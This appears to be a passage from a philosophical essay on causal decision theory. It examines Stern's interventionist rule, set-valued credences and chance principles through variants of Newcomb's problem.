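Stern's first solution, in a 2017 paper called *Interventionist decision theory*, was to stop the act from affecting the agent's confidence in the models. Each candidate K is a causal graph paired with a chance distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for that graph. The rule is

Value of a = Σ Pr(K) × E[U | do(A = a), K].

The weights are the agent's present credences in the candidates, and they are the same for both acts. In the example with the two psychologists, taking one box has an expected value of 0.5 × $860,000 + 0.5 × $140,000 = $500,000, and taking both has an expected value of $501,000.

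The candidate graphs can differ in their arrows as well as their probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a small probability e to a graph in which the act influences the earlier forecast. Taking both boxes loses $809,000 if that graph is correct and gains $1,000 otherwise, so the agent should take both only if e is below 1 in 810. The threshold is the same for an agent who is unsure whether they are intervening, but here the doubt is about whether the past is fixed, and even a strict causal decision theorist has to take that doubt into account.

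Stern intended the rule to repair David Lewis's version of CDT, in which the agent averages over complete descriptions of how everything they care about depends on their acts. James Joyce objected that nobody can hold such a description in mind. Stern's candidates need to include only the variables the agent considers relevant and their common causes. A candidate can also leave open the chance that the agent will decide one way or the other, because the formula never uses it. This is useful because some philosophers doubt that people can assign probabilities to decisions they are still making.

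Two-boxers who adopt Stern's rule must again give up the truism that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off. Under the rule, the agent takes both boxes and then expects $213,000, knowing that they would have expected $788,000 after taking one. The rule also still treats a choice as an intervention, so the doubts about treating choices that way apply to it too.

### Models that share a graph

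The rule's advice depends on which candidate models the agent averages over. Schwarz's two models have the same graph, but the opaque box is full in one and empty in the other. Two-boxing is better in both, even without interventions.

The psychologists' models also share a graph, but they don't have this effect. Suppose F is idle and we condition on the act inside each model. In the first psychologist's model, taking one box is worth about $945,000 and taking two about $340,000. In the second's, they are worth about $661,000 and $56,000. The averages are roughly $803,000 and $198,000, so the agent takes one box. Each model leaves the forecast uncertain, and the act remains evidence about it. Averaging can replace the do-operator only if every candidate model fixes what is in the box.

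Whether the agent has more than one candidate for the graph's probabilities depends on what those probabilities are. If they are frequencies among players, the predictor's record can determine them, and an agent who knows the full record has only one candidate. If they are chances at the moment of decision, the forecast is already settled and its chance is 0 or 1, so the agent always has two candidates. Schwarz preferred chances until he saw that they conflict with Minimality, the axiom against superfluous arrows.

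Stern has a related reason for not using chances of Lewis's kind, which are always 0 or 1 for past events. A variable whose value is fixed can't be correlated with anything, so a graph with such chances could not show that predispositions influence forecasts. Stern instead treats chances as relative to a body of evidence. For example, a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, but a chance of 1 given a reliable oracle's report that it will. This lets the predictor's record count as a fact about chances even after the forecast, but it means Stern needs the do-operator to reach two-boxing.

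### Keeping a set of probabilities

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019), in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, try to keep a Markov condition for credences. They represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability distributions rather than just one, and require the condition's independences to hold in every one of them.

For the forecasters, the set would contain the pessimist's distribution and the optimist's. Learning that it rains leaves the probability of bad air at 0.8 in the pessimist's distribution and 0.4 in the optimist's. The set does not contain the average of the two, because rain and bad air are not independent in the average. It also need not contain a distribution that combines a 0.8 chance of rain with a 0.4 chance of bad air, which neither forecaster believes.

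An agent with such a set needs a rule for choosing. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, studies a rule under which an option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one member of the set. With the two psychologists, intervening to take both boxes is better by $1,000 under every member, so it is the only admissible choice. The agent gets CDT's recommendation while using conditional expectation throughout.

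This works by preventing the agent from learning which member of the set to trust. Suppose both forecasters made the same daily forecasts for the whole of July and treated the days as independent, and the air has been bad on 25 of the first 30 days. An agent who began by trusting them equally should now favour the pessimist by about 138,000 to 1. But if the agent only updates each distribution separately, as is usual with such sets, the probability of bad air on the 31st is still 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. The agent could permissibly buy or refuse a $50 ticket that pays $100 if the air is bad that day, just as on the 1st.

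Stern accepts that people sometimes have no opinion about which distribution is right, and that a set of distributions may then represent their beliefs well. But the agent in his example does have an opinion, since they trust the forecasters equally. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed can surely give heads a credence of 0.75. According to Stern, nearly all defenders of set-valued credences agree that an agent who has weights for the distributions should use them.

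Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that they are undecided about this case. They think it would be unreasonable to ignore the weights, and suggest that the agent's beliefs might consist of the set and the weights together. A Markov condition could then still hold in some form. But the agent would again face the original problem of whether to evaluate an act with its present weights, as Stern's 2017 rule does, or with the weights it would have after learning of the act, as Glymour and Meek's method does.

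Independence can also be defined in more than one way for a set of probability distributions. *Imprecise Bayesian Networks as Causal Models* (2018) contrasts independence in every member of the set with a weaker notion, which requires only that learning one variable keep the probability of the other within its original range. In one example, the colour of a first ball determines which of two urns a second ball comes from. Each urn is known only to contain between 30% and 70% red balls. The true chance of drawing a red second ball could be 69% after a red ball and 37% after a white one. The first colour would then influence the second, but the two would still count as independent in the weaker sense.

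The stronger notion avoids this result but has trouble when the agent is unsure which arrows the graph should have. If X and Y are independent in some members of the set and dependent in others, an arrow between them is unnecessary for the first group but may be needed for the second, so no single graph has a clear causal reading for the whole set. Stern's 2017 rule handles such doubts more easily because each candidate has its own graph.

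### Giving a free choice the same chance in every model

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern returns to Glymour and Meek's formula and restricts the chances instead. The dependence between two variables disappears if every candidate model assigns the same chances to one of them. The models will often differ on the chances of the forecast, so Stern requires them to assign the same chances to the choice.

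Suppose every candidate K gives the intervention "set to one" the same chance, c, and treats it as independent of whether the box is full. Then

Pr(F = set to one, million) = Σ Pr(K) × c × Pr(million | K)

= c × Σ Pr(K) × Pr(million | K) = Pr(F = set to one) × Pr(million).

The last step holds because the average of chances that all equal c is c. If the psychologists agree about how likely the agent is to choose one box, the choice gives no evidence about which of them is right. Had both put that chance at 0.5, or both at 0.7, the probability of the million would have been 0.5 after either choice, and taking both boxes would have been better by the usual $1,000.

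Stern considers two principles that would ensure this agreement. According to *Chance Transparency*, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option, whatever those chances are. According to *Chance Indifference*, a choice is genuine only if all the options have the same chance, which is 0.5 when there are two options.

Transparency is enough for decisions without oracles. Stern supports it by appealing to philosophers of action who hold that people know what they intend without observing themselves. This support seems too weak, because a person may know directly that they intend to take one box without knowing whether the chance of their doing so was 0.6 or 0.9 a minute earlier.

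Indifference gives the missing probability and also covers decisions with oracles, as in the birthweight problem. Stern thinks it is common sense that a choice isn't fully ours if the chances already inclined us towards it. Any inclination has to come from the agent, not from chances settled beforehand.

But inclinations often do both. If someone who has refused bribes all their life is offered another, the chance that they will accept is far below one half because of their honesty, which is as much their own as anything could be. Under Indifference, however, their refusal is not a genuine choice, and the norms of rational choice don't apply to it.

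The principle also depends on how we list the options. If the agent can take one box or two, each option has a chance of 1/2. If we distinguish taking one box with the left hand from taking it with the right, each of the three options has a chance of 1/3, and one-boxing has a chance of 2/3. Both lists describe the same person at the same moment, so at most one of them can satisfy Indifference. This doesn't affect the proof, which requires only that the models agree, but it does make it harder to believe that a choice is free because its options have equal chances.

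In Newcomb's problem, Indifference also implies that few of the players in the predictor's record were genuinely choosing. A predictor can be right only half the time about interventions that are equally likely to go either way, whatever it forecasts. If it was right about 90.5% of all players, then at most 19% of them were genuinely choosing, and fewer if it also made errors about the others. If it was right about 99%, the limit is 2%.

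The two psychologists show how far Stern's view has changed. Both give unequal chances to the agent's options, so under Indifference the agent knows that they have no genuine choice, and the theory doesn't recommend either option. Joyce had once suggested a similar defence of Pearl's formula to Stern, who rejected it in his dissertation. Stern argued that an agent who is sure that nothing in the graph determines their choice seems to have every reason to think the choice is up to them. His objection still looks sound. Under the 2017 rule, this agent should take both boxes whatever the chances are, and Stern still considers that rule an option for causal decision theorists who are willing to give up conditional expectation.
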